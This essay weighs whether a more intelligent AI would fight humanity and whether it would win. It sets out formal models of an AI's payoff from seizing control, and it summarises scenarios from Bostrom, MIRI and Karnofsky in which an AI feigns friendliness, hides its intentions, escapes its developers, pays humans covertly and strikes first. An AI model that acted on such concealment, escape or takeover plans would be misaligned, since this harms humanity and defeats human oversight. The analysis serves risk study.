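# Whether a more intelligent AI would come into conflict with humanity, and whether it would win

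## The two questions and the terms they use

Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing harm, have long asked whether a machine more intelligent than any human would come into conflict with humanity, and which side would win. In the simplest case, an AI runs on a company's computers, and the company's operators can switch it off. The AI's goals differ from the operators' goals, and both sides know this. The AI also reasons better than the operators, so it plans further ahead, notices their mistakes sooner and predicts much of what they will do next.

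Whether an AI and its operators would fight is a separate question from who would win. Writers often run the two together, as if conflicting goals and a capable AI were enough to cause a war. The philosopher Simon Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that most conflicts do not end in war, because both sides would lose something that a settlement would save. He counts any large-scale, violent and sustained conflict that the parties fight to achieve some goal as war, and he leaves open whether the AI side would be one system acting alone, many identical copies, or something closer to a government of different AIs. A fight between an AI and its operators might be far smaller, at least at first. The AI might disable its off switch or copy itself elsewhere, and the operators would try to stop it.

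### How the likely winner affects the decision to fight

A side that is sure of losing rarely starts a fight, and a side that is sure of winning has little reason to bargain. The first half of that can be put in numbers. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, treats the AI's choice as a sum over time. The AI earns a reward of 1 for every time step in which it runs. In each step the humans may shut it down for good, with probability s. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the AI cares about later steps (at γ = 0.99, each step counts for 99% of the one before). An AI that never resists can expect a total of

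1 / (1 − γ(1 − s)).

An AI that seizes control at once gives up the current step's reward, pays a one-off cost C, and then runs for ever without risk, which is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C.

Suppose the AI's discount factor γ is 0.99 and its risk of shutdown per step s is 0.01. Compliance is then worth 50.25 and seizing control is worth 99 − C, where C is the reward the AI loses by fighting, so the AI does better by fighting as long as C is less than 48.75 steps' worth of reward. For a less patient AI, with γ = 0.9 and s = 0.1, C would have to be less than about 3.74.

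Saklakov assumes that every attempt to seize control succeeds, so his model doesn't address who would win. To include that question, suppose an attempt succeeds with probability p and failure means permanent shutdown. The value of fighting becomes pγ / (1 − γ) − C. With the first set of numbers and C = 0, the AI gains by fighting only if p exceeds 50.25/99, or about 51%, so it would not fight if it expected to lose.

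However, this result depends heavily on the risk of shutdown. If that risk rises to 10% per step, the break-even point drops to about 9%, and if shutdown is certain, it drops to about 1%. A side that will probably lose keeps the peace only while peace is worth something to it. An AI that expects its operators to delete it tomorrow gives up almost nothing by fighting today, even with almost no chance of winning. The calculation therefore depends from the start on what the operators intend.

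The other half of the claim, about the side that is sure of winning, explains why Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. The wider the gap in power, the less the stronger side loses in a conflict, and at the extreme it has no reason to bargain. People don't bargain with ants before stepping on an anthill. Nor do operators need to bargain with an AI system as long as the off switch works and they trust it, since they can retrain or delete the system without asking what it would accept. The bargaining model of war applies when both sides have something to lose, and it treats fighting as a failure to agree on a division that both would have preferred. We therefore need some estimate of who would win before we can ask whether the two sides would settle.

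### Terms

Several words in this debate have more than one meaning, and a few of the definitions people use already imply a conclusion.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | A system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | One system that outdoes leading mathematicians, chip designers, negotiators and military planners at their own work |
| Power | The ability to bring about outcomes that others oppose, including through authority, allies, money and force | A judge who can jail a defendant much cleverer than she is |
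| Power asymmetry | A situation in which one side can impose far more on the other than it can suffer in return | A person and an ant-hill |
| Win probability (p) | The chance that a given side would win if the two sides fought now | An AI with p = 0.2 would lose four such fights in five |
| Decisive strategic advantage | A lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination | A present-day army, fully supplied, in the year 1000 |
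| AI takeover | An outcome in which AI systems, against human wishes, hold control over the future that humans cannot take back | AI systems run the armies, banks and power grids, and no vote or order can remove them |

The definition of superintelligence matters most. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, uses a stronger definition than the cognitive one. MIRI (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that can substantially surpass humans in "all strategically relevant activities", including economic, scientific and military activity. Accepting this definition mostly settles the second question, whether the AI would win, because a system that surpasses humans at military activity would more or less by definition beat them in a war. Under the cognitive definition, it at least makes sense to suppose that a superintelligence might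 lose. "Intelligence" is similarly ambiguous, since some writers use it to mean skill at reasoning and others success at achieving goals.

In the case of the company and its AI, the AI reasons better, but the operators have more power because they own the machines. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a paper that models relations between humans and more capable AI, lists two ways humans can affect the AI, through the resources they provide, such as labor and chips, and through the harm they can do to it. Humans could lose either one. If the AI finds another source of chips, or spreads to machines the operators can't reach, the operators lose some of their advantage, and the AI may become the more powerful side even if neither side's intelligence changes.

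The word "now" in the definition of win probability matters for the same reason. An AI whose chances are poor now but improving has a reason to wait, and its operators have a reason to hurry. Saklakov's AI never waits, but only because he assumes that its chance of success is 100% from the first step and that its costs stay constant.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It describes a lead over everyone else, which its holder may never use. "Takeover" means that someone has gained control, whether by using such a lead or in some other way. The lead is also relative to the opposition. The entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds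 that dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, because a ruler has to survive any attacks that follow.

### Takeover, extinction and misuse

Takeover needs to be distinguished from human extinction, partly because ruling humanity is different from destroying it. An AI might release an engineered disease that killed everyone, then stop running when the power stations failed. Humanity would be extinct, but nothing would be in control. AI systems might also gain irrevocable control of the future while billions of people went on living under them, comfortably or not.

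MIRI expects an AI victory and human extinction to come together. *The Problem*, an introduction to the subject that MIRI published on its website in February 2025, argues that air, water, sunlight and food all consist of matter or energy that an AI could use for its own ends, and that heat and waste from fast-growing machine industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within months, even if the AI no longer saw humans as a threat. This claim about what an AI would do after winning needs support beyond any argument that it would win.

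Misuse of AI by humans is different from an AI takeover, though it may also be terrible. If a general overthrows a government by using obedient AI systems to run surveillance and drones, the AI adds to the general's power, but the fight is between groups of humans. Such a group could in principle hold a decisive strategic advantage too, since the definition doesn't require the holder to be a machine. MIRI doubts that this could happen with superintelligence, because it thinks the system would control its builder. Whether MIRI is right depends on whether the builder can control what the system aims at. If the builder can, the outcome is a human dictatorship aided by AI.

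### From Turing and Good to Yudkowsky and Soares

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture by Wilks (2019), quotes a warning that the mathematician Alan Turing gave in 1951. Turing supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people, and that people might keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, he thought, humans as a species should feel greatly humbled. In this passage, superior machine intelligence threatens human pride, but people still control the power supply.

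I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, gave the idea its usual form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) described a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good argued that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that humans would not need to invent anything else after the first such machine.

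Good added the condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage tend to leave this out. Good's argument, if it works, shows that a gap in intellect would open and keep growing. It does not show that this gap would lead to control over armies, factories or the electricity supply. The condition is important because Good's only answer to how people would keep control was the hope that the machine would help them.

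He was also generally hopeful. His paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, though nobody did. By 1998 he had changed his mind about the benefits. In a biographical note that Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, Good wrote of himself in the third person that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He wrote that international competition would prevent humans from stopping the machines from taking over, and that he thought we were lemmings. He blamed rivalry between humans, and did not say that the machines would simply outthink us.

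Bostrom's *Superintelligence* supplied much of what Good had left out, arguing that a superintelligence would be hard to control and might gain a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to take over the world in pursuit of its goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, and his colleague Nate Soares put the bleakest version of this view before a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Problem* contains a sentence almost identical to that title, and predicts that superintelligent systems will gain a decisive strategic advantage "very quickly". MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction without an aggressive policy response at more than 90%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom MIRI quotes, has at different times given 10% within twenty years and more than 50%. These estimates are hard to compare because each combines guesses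 about whether anyone will build such a system, what its goals would be, whether it would come into conflict with humanity, and who would win.

### Two assumptions about the AI's goals

All of this assumes that the AI wants something that humans do not want it to have. The usual support for this assumption is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) states, with some caveats, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This means only that a brilliant machine with alien goals is possible. To argue that one is likely, writers point to how developers build these systems. Engineers reward a modern AI's behavior during training rather than writing a goal into it, and the system ends up with whatever internal aims happened to produce that behavior. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected humans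 for leaving descendants and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until they invented junk food. Goldstein adds that a goal may fit the designer's intent in training but fail to fit it in new surroundings. These are reasons to expect some mismatch, but they do not settle how large it would be or whether it would be worth fighting over.

The second assumption is that, whatever its final goal, the AI would have reason to keep running and to gather resources, even without a survival instinct. A system trying to prove theorems will prove fewer if someone switches it off and more if it has more computers. The same is true of a system trying to make money or cure a disease. Humans who might switch it off, or build a rival system with other goals, then become obstacles. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complains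 that earlier writers worried about an AI pursuing its assigned objective in unforeseen ways and neglected the chance that it might attack because it saw humans as a threat to its existence.

In support, Saklakov cites a mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed that across a broad class of decision problems, the best policy for almost any randomly chosen reward avoids shutdown. But training does not produce rewards at random, and a developer who succeeded in making an AI care about obeying its operators would have produced an exception. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, therefore present the case for power-seeking as holding "under certain assumptions". An AI with a reason to avoid shutdown also may not have enough reason to fight. Saklakov calculates that even the patient AI, facing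 a 1% risk at every step, does better to accept that risk if fighting would reduce its reward by more than 48.75 steps' worth.

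## Whether intelligence amounts to power

The claim that the more intelligent side would win a conflict is nearly true by definition if "intelligence" is meant broadly, as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of situations, since beating an opponent is one way of achieving a goal. Intelligence can also be meant narrowly, as skill at reasoning, learning and solving technical problems, regardless of what that skill achieves. The claim is then empirical and could easily be false, since plenty of excellent reasoners lose elections and wars.

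### The broad sense and the narrow sense

The broad sense is usually credited to the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who examined more than 70 existing definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they wrote that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They wanted a definition that would work for machines, which IQ doesn't because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. The "wide range" is also important. Legg and Hutter point out that if someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until humans reworked it.

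The narrow sense is closer to what people mean when they call someone clever. The psychologist Lewis Terman defined intelligence as the ability to think abstractly, which Legg and Hutter found unhelpful because it leaves "abstract thinking" undefined. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes "the ability to solve hard problems" and a definition that falls between the two senses, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" matters because someone's ability to achieve goals can depend on much more than their own thinking. A president can achieve a great deal by signing an order, but the people who obey it do most of the work.

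Legg and Hutter also turned the broad sense into a formula. They score an agent π by

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all the environments μ that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward on offer never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in an environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for much more than complicated ones. An environment that takes 2 bits to describe has a weight of 1/4, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024.

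Everitt, Lea and Hutter wrote in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that this definition "measures what matters for control". They added that if two agents with very different scores have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed.

Even in the broad sense, though, this doesn't quite follow. The score is a weighted total, so an agent can have the higher score and still be worse at the particular conflict that takes place. Suppose there are only three environments, which take 2, 3 and 10 bits to describe. Agent A earns 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 in them, and agent B earns 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. A's score is about 0.338 and B's is about 0.301, so A counts as more intelligent. But B does nine times better in the most complicated environment, which is presumably the one most like a war. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025)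 supports measuring decisions across many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for favoring the simple ones.

The score also compares agents that start from the same position. To calculate it, we would put A in an environment, then put B in the same position, and see which earned more. In a real conflict, the two sides start from different positions, and one may be able to switch the other off.

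Arguments about AI can easily shift from the narrow sense of "intelligence" to the broad one. Suppose a new AI system proves theorems that no living mathematician could prove, and writes better software than any human team. An observer concludes that the system is more intelligent than humans. He adds that more intelligent agents get their way in conflicts with less intelligent ones, and infers that the system would defeat humanity. The theorems and software are his only evidence, and they show that the system is more intelligent only in the narrow sense. But his claim about conflicts is obviously true only in the broad sense. The system might also be good at getting hold of money, allies and weapons, but he would have to show this to repair the argument.

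### Authority and trust

Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2026 essay that people tend to confuse superintelligence in science and technology with the ability to gain power. He recalls defining intelligence, in a conversation, as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that, by his definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Defining intelligence as scientific and technical ability avoids this odd result, but it also removes the link with power, since physicists don't run the world. Patel guesses that extreme power may correlate even less with this kind of intelligence than with height.

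The Stalin example is a little unfair to Legg and Hutter, because their definition requires success in many environments and Stalin lived in only one. Nobody knows how he would have done as a medieval farmer, or even in Soviet politics without control over the party's appointments. But the example shows that people's achievements are a poor guide to their ability, because so much of what they achieve comes from the position they hold.

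Patel thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate, and that government gives its president a lot of authority. Patel thinks games like Go and Diplomacy give people the wrong intuitions because their designers made them to isolate and reward strategic reasoning. He accepts that an AI could seek power, and that a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But AI systems are currently getting smarter through training on economically valuable tasks like coding, which he thinks has no strong connection with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and does not expect a single AI to outthink the world.

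In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly separate intelligence into capability and power, saying that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it hard to reason clearly (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They suggest ways for operators to limit a highly capable system's power, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes and "least privilege", the practice of giving a program access only to what its task requires. They also argue that humans owe their power to tools, not to raw intelligence. If AI is another tool, then better AI makes people more powerful, and controlling AI becomes a growing part of people's jobs.

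This is convincing for AI systems that do what their users want. However, an AI with conflicting goals could also use tools for its own purposes, including software, laboratories and money, if it got access to them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor do not apply their account of how humans and AI would divide the work to superintelligent AI, because they consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Their reasons for expecting humans to keep control therefore apply less to the case that worries MIRI, in which a system surpasses humans at everything of strategic importance.

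Several of Patel's readers objected that intelligence matters more for power than he allows. One asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Reaching the top also takes charisma, a desire for power and a tolerance for risk, but intelligence is still important. Another reader thought Patel was treating intelligence as mainly technical ability, when power often depends on a wider set of abilities. Persuading people and building coalitions are cognitive skills too, and an AI could have them. An EA Forum commenter on *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* added that people with authority may not understand what they could do with it. The commenter thinks Trump, for example, has little sense of what physics and technology could achieve when combined with control over human labor.

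These replies are right that persuasion takes intelligence, and researchers have measured how persuasive current AI systems are. But persuasion is only part of authority. Soldiers will obey a president they dislike and find unconvincing, because he holds the office. An AI that doesn't hold the office would have to persuade or impersonate someone who does, and that person's subordinates might check an order before carrying it out. People may also distrust an AI even when its arguments are good, because they know it has goals of its own.

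One reader accepted that groups hold power. A single human on the savannah isn't very powerful, this reader wrote, but a single AI is already a group, because it can copy itself and the copies can share memories and weights (the numbers that store what a neural network has learned). The copies would also communicate more easily with each other than with humans. This is a better objection to Patel, since it starts from his own view that power comes from cooperation. A human company needs contracts, managers and pay to get a thousand strangers to work together, while a thousand copies with the same goal might need very little of that. They would still need access to something outside their own computers, and at first only humans could provide that access.

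### Studies of intelligence and leadership

*Intelligence and leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined the results of 151 independent samples from 96 sources and found a correlation of .21 between intelligence and leadership, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation rose to .27 after correcting for range restriction, which means that people in such samples differ less in intelligence than people in general do. If both traits follow bell curves, a correlation of .27 implies that the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would be the better leader about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

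It's unclear how much of this effect comes from intelligence itself. DeRue, Nahrgang and colleagues (2011) point out that earlier reviews looked at one kind of trait at a time. Personality traits correlated with leadership effectiveness at .16 to .24, about as strongly as intelligence did, and nobody had tested whether the effects were independent. Judge and his colleagues also found that leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent people seemed than with their scores on written tests, perhaps because being in charge makes some people seem intelligent.

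Too much intelligence may even hurt a leader's reputation. *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) covers 379 mid-level leaders, nearly all of them from seven multinational companies. The leaders took the Wonderlic, a short IQ test, and their subordinates, peers and superiors rated their leadership. In the main analysis, which used the 171 leaders with complete data, ratings rose with IQ up to a score of about 120 and then fell. By a score of 128, higher IQ went with clearly worse ratings.

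The researchers had expected a peak at an IQ of about 124, based on a theory Simonton published in 1985. According to the theory, people struggle to follow a leader who is much more intelligent than they are, but a leader who isn't intelligent enough is open to criticism from cleverer rivals. The best compromise is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 IQ points, above the group's average, so a cleverer group would want a cleverer leader. The researchers took the average among these leaders' subordinates to be 106.

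Antonakis and his colleagues stress that they measured perceptions, and that a very intelligent leader might be effective without appearing so. They cite Simonton's work on US presidents, in which estimated intelligence correlated at .55 with historians' ratings of presidential performance. The brightest presidents also tended to win by the narrowest margins. The intelligence estimates should be treated with some caution, since a historian who admires a president may also be inclined to think him clever.

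The explanation for the peak may not apply to an AI. Simonton's theory assumes that leaders do not simplify what they say, because simple language would seem condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. A politician giving a speech has to talk to everybody in the same way, but an AI that talks to people one at a time could use plain language with one and technical language with the next, so it might avoid the penalty.

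Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who has written that IQ is only modestly correlated with income among individuals but strongly correlated with national outcomes when countries are compared. Patel attributes the difference to spillovers, since more intelligent societies cooperate more, save more and can organize projects as complicated as semiconductor manufacturing. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died poor and was buried in an unmarked grave, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire. So a person's intelligence might produce a great deal of power without giving that person much of it. A large group of AI copies could keep more of these benefits for itself if the copies worked mainly with each other.

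National comparisons are hard to interpret, however. Averaging over millions of people cancels out individual luck, which tends to raise a correlation even without spillovers. Cause and effect may also run in both directions. In an interview Patel published in 2025, the Harvard evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich says that reducing infectious disease in a population raises its IQ. Rich countries can afford to do that, so some of the correlation may come from wealth raising IQ.

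### Gaps outside the human range

All of these studies compare humans with other humans, and the gap between humans and a superintelligence might be far larger. A standard statistical formula shows why this matters. Suppose intelligence has a correlation of r with success, and we then multiply the spread of intelligence by u while leaving everything else the same. The correlation becomes

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

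With u = 1.3, a correlation of .21 becomes about .27, which matches the correction Judge and his colleagues made. With u = 10, a correlation of .27 becomes .94. So a trait that makes little difference among people with similar scores could almost entirely determine outcomes when the gaps are ten times as large.

Everitt and colleagues credit the computer scientist Toby Walsh with the example of a dog that will never beat a decent human at chess, however much we speed up its thinking. The example is meant to cast doubt on the idea that faster computers must eventually become smarter than people. But it also shows the danger of studying a narrow range of intelligence. A researcher who tested only dogs would find that the clever ones played chess no better than the stupid ones, and might conclude that intelligence has nothing to do with chess.

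The formula assumes that each extra unit of intelligence keeps adding the same amount of success, and there is no evidence that this holds far above the human range. In Antonakis's data, the relationship stops being linear well within that range. Above it, more intelligence might keep adding to success, or it might add less as other things, such as missing information or uncooperative people, became the main obstacle. Patel's observation that physicists don't run the world and the correlation of .94 are therefore equally weak evidence about whether a superintelligence could run it.

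### Gorillas and accumulated culture

Because human data is lacking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares species. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on what humans decide, which Russell attributes to our greater intelligence. Humans may end up in the gorillas' position if they build machines more intelligent than themselves. He calls this the gorilla problem.

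The comparison is powerful because the gap is large and the outcome is so one-sided, but it doesn't generalize to every species. Humans are even further ahead of bacteria in intelligence, yet have never brought them under control to the same extent. Legg and Hutter remark that if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth.

Henrich disagrees with the usual explanation of human success and thinks humans dominate because they accumulate culture, meaning the tools, techniques and institutions that each generation learns from the last and adds to. Harvard Magazine (2023) reports his view that the human capacity for culture was a specialized product of natural selection, not a by-product of intelligence.

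Some of Henrich's evidence comes from contests between human groups. About 70,000 years ago, a population of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people in the Near East began to expand across Eurasia, where Neanderthals and other kinds of human already lived. Neanderthals had larger brains, and primates with larger brains are usually better at solving problems, so Henrich thinks the newcomers may have been less able as individuals. But ancient DNA suggests that Neanderthals lived in very small groups and that the expanding population was larger, which would have let more people share and preserve inventions. Brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, though, and Henrich admits that nobody knows exactly what gave the newcomers their advantage.

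Henrich's Arctic example is clearer. The Inuit spread from northern Alaska to Greenland with bows, dogs, sleds and whaling boats, and wiped out the Dorset people, who had no bows. Henrich believes the Dorset had probably once had better technology but lost it after they scattered and fell out of contact with each other, which would explain the outcome even if the Inuit were no cleverer.

He also points to how badly intelligent people do without the right culture. Stranded European explorers regularly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years. Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains cyanide, and South Americans developed a long process for removing it. Rinsing the root improves the taste but leaves enough cyanide to build up in the body, so an intelligent newcomer could easily stop too early. When traders brought the plant to Africa, people there prepared it badly and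 developed goiter and other effects of cyanide.

Russell and Henrich are partly explaining different things. Henrich's contests, between humans and other humans or their close relatives, show that culture can outweigh differences in individual ability. They do not show why gorillas have so little culture. Much of the reason must be mental, since humans are far better at learning complicated skills from each other. So Russell is right that a difference between minds lies behind human control of gorillas. But that difference took a very long time to produce control, and it worked through groups, as an unarmed human alone in a forest full of gorillas would have no control over them.

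If accumulated knowledge matters more than individual brainpower, as in Henrich's account, an AI trained on text might become powerful without reasoning much better than a clever human. Current AI systems learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, so they start with much of what people took thousands of generations to discover, and one system can know more medicine, law and engineering than any one person. Copies that shared what they learned would also avoid the Dorset's problem of losing contact. Henrich's account is more reassuring about a brilliant machine with no culture, which would be like a stranded explorer.

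However, a lot of culture isn't in text. When researchers asked Hadza bow makers in Tanzania how their bows worked, the makers understood some of the mechanics but not the compression of the wood, which matters a great deal. They could make a good bow without being able to explain all of it, so a written account of what they said would leave out part of the skill. Henrich also thinks that new techniques often begin as mistakes, and that institutions get better when more groups try different things. Identical copies of an AI might tend to make the same mistakes, and so discover less than an equal number of different people.

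Humans also keep their culture when an AI learns it. The Inuit had bows that the Dorset lacked, but an AI that had read all of chemistry would face people who still had the chemists and the laboratories. To gain an advantage, it would need to combine existing knowledge better than they could, or add to it faster. Knowing about an institution also doesn't make an AI a member of it. An AI could know all of company law and still need a human to sign the forms for its bank account.

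## The argument that a more intelligent AI would prevail

Many writers think that an AI that needs a human to sign the forms for its bank account would not stay weak for long. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claim that superintelligences would beat humanity as easily as today's chess programs beat the best human players. A review of the book in Lawfare lists whether superintelligences would win as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open and perhaps could not settle.

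The claim rests on a chain of four premises:

1. An AI comes to exceed humans at every task that matters strategically.
2. It turns that ability into practical capability, such as money, machines and weapons, faster than anyone else can respond.
3. No rival can match it at that time, and the possible rivals include other AIs.
4. Humanity's material advantage is too small to stop it, or humans don't use that advantage in time because the AI hides its intentions.

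If all four premises are true, the AI gains a decisive strategic advantage. Premise 1 is not enough on its own, because a system could plan a war better than any general and still have no army. Someone who thought each premise 80% likely, given that the earlier ones are true, would put the chance that all four are true at about 41%. The chance of an AI victory could be higher, since an AI might win in a way that doesn't require all four.

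### Bostrom's path from preparation to open action

Bostrom gives two chapters of *Superintelligence* to this argument. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, summarizes the first in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), written for an online reading group. In that chapter, Bostrom asks whether a single project could get far enough ahead to dictate the future. That depends on the gap between the leader and everyone else, and a faster "takeoff" (the rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it) widens the gap. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If each improvement speeds up the one after it, a rival that starts only slightly later can still be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence.

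The reading group's notes on the other chapter, *Superintelligence 8*, describe a possible takeover in four phases. In the first, which Bostrom calls pre-criticality, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly useful for improving its own design. Recursive self-improvement begins when the AI does most of that work itself. This leads to an intelligence explosion and perhaps gives the AI any strategic abilities it still lacked, such as hacking or persuasion. During covert preparation, it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be friendly, and escapes its developers' control if it has to. During overt implementation, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing humans so that they can't resist.

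During the covert phase, the AI would have to acquire what it lacks while people could still switch it off. In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, MIRI expects a superintelligence to give no cause for alarm until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. If it needed people to do physical work before then, it could pay someone over the internet without revealing the work's purpose or that an AI had ordered it. MIRI thinks any period in which the AI still needed humans to keep things running would be short, because companies are likely to hand over more and more of their infrastructure to AI anyway. It adds that algae can double in less than a day, so a machine or organism built along similar lines could grow from one copy to about a billion in a month.

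As a minimum for what a superintelligence could do, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each would do about 190 years of thinking in a week. MIRI rounds this up to two hundred years of scientific progress, a stronger claim because experiments and construction take time however fast the scientists think. MIRI concedes that technology would not advance 10,000 times faster, but it expects a superintelligence to avoid much of the delay by planning carefully, as the designers of space probes do, and by working with very small machines that can run experiments quickly.

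### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, thinks that AIs could win without being much more intelligent than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he supposes that a company has built an AI that can do more or less anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes much more computing power than running it, so after training, the company can use the same hardware to run a great many copies.

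Karnofsky takes his figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing computers with brains. He assumes that training takes 10^30 elementary calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 per second. The training budget would therefore pay for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work.

A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so this comes to roughly 317 million years of work, which Karnofsky rounds to 300 million copies running for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work for Google and more than 100 times the number in the US armed forces, including reserves. It is also about 6% of the world's working-age population.

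The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Karnofsky assumes that the AI arrives fairly early, around 2036. He also assumes that training it takes about ten times as much computing power as Cotra's central estimate of what will be available by then, and that running a copy takes about a tenth of her central estimate. Using her central figure for running a copy would reduce the number of copies to about 30 million, and also lowering the training figure to what she expects to be available in 2036 would reduce it to about 3 million. However, Karnofsky points out that Cotra's central assumptions about what training requires would give more copies than his, because the AI would arrive later and training would take far more computing power. Finally, he assumes that the owner can use all of the training hardware to run copies, and that each copy does as much as a human worker.

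Karnofsky expects the population of AI copies to grow as they earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run on less of it. They would still need somewhere safe from shutdown, which he calls an "AI headquarters". For instance, human allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names, or the copies could pretend to do ordinary work on a company's machines while doing something else. He thinks the danger might be even greater if humans cautiously ran only a few AIs, since an AI that escaped would find plenty of unused computing power and little competition for it.

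Karnofsky's version of the argument doesn't require superhuman reasoning, but it explicitly assumes that the copies work together against us. He asks the reader to suppose that, "for some weird reason", humans keep designing AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. A large population of AIs that mostly did their jobs would be a much smaller threat. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that what matters is how much thinking AIs devote to gaining power for themselves, which may be a tiny share of the total. If a tenth of Karnofsky's copies had goals of their own, and each could spend a tenth of its time on them without anyone noticing, humanity would face the equivalent of 3 million full-time workers. That is somewhat larger than the US armed forces, but the AIs would have no weapons or bodies.

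### Whether an AI would exceed humans at everything that matters

The usual evidence for premise 1 is that machines rarely stop at the human level. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that began with no knowledge of the board game Go and became better than any human in three days. MIRI also argues that computers have physical advantages, since a transistor can switch at least ten million times faster than a neuron. Engineers can give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of human brains.

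But Go may be an unusual case. In an earlier version of its essay, MIRI claimed that AI vastly outstrips humans at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where AI safety researchers discuss their work, objected that this was false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming. By Grace's dates, chess computers reached amateur level in the 1950s and world champion level in 1997. A defender of the essay agreed that the sentence was exaggerated and suggested saying instead that humans can usually no longer compete within a handful of years after AI becomes competitive.

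The reader replied that even this changes the argument for takeover, because if AIs about as good as people exist for several years before any AI is wildly superhuman, humans will have those AIs working for them when a superintelligence arrives. The reader guessed, without calculating it, that a three-year window of this kind would make an AI takeover about three times less likely, so a detail that seems small in MIRI's account could matter a lot.

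Another of Grace's doubts about premise 1 is that some tasks leave little room for improvement. No machine can beat a careful person at tic-tac-toe, and an AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people do, because small errors in the starting measurements grow so quickly. But she accepts that competitive tasks are different, because a lawyer, trader or general only has to be better than the opponent to win. A limit on what thinking can achieve might therefore narrow an AI's margin of victory without preventing it from winning.

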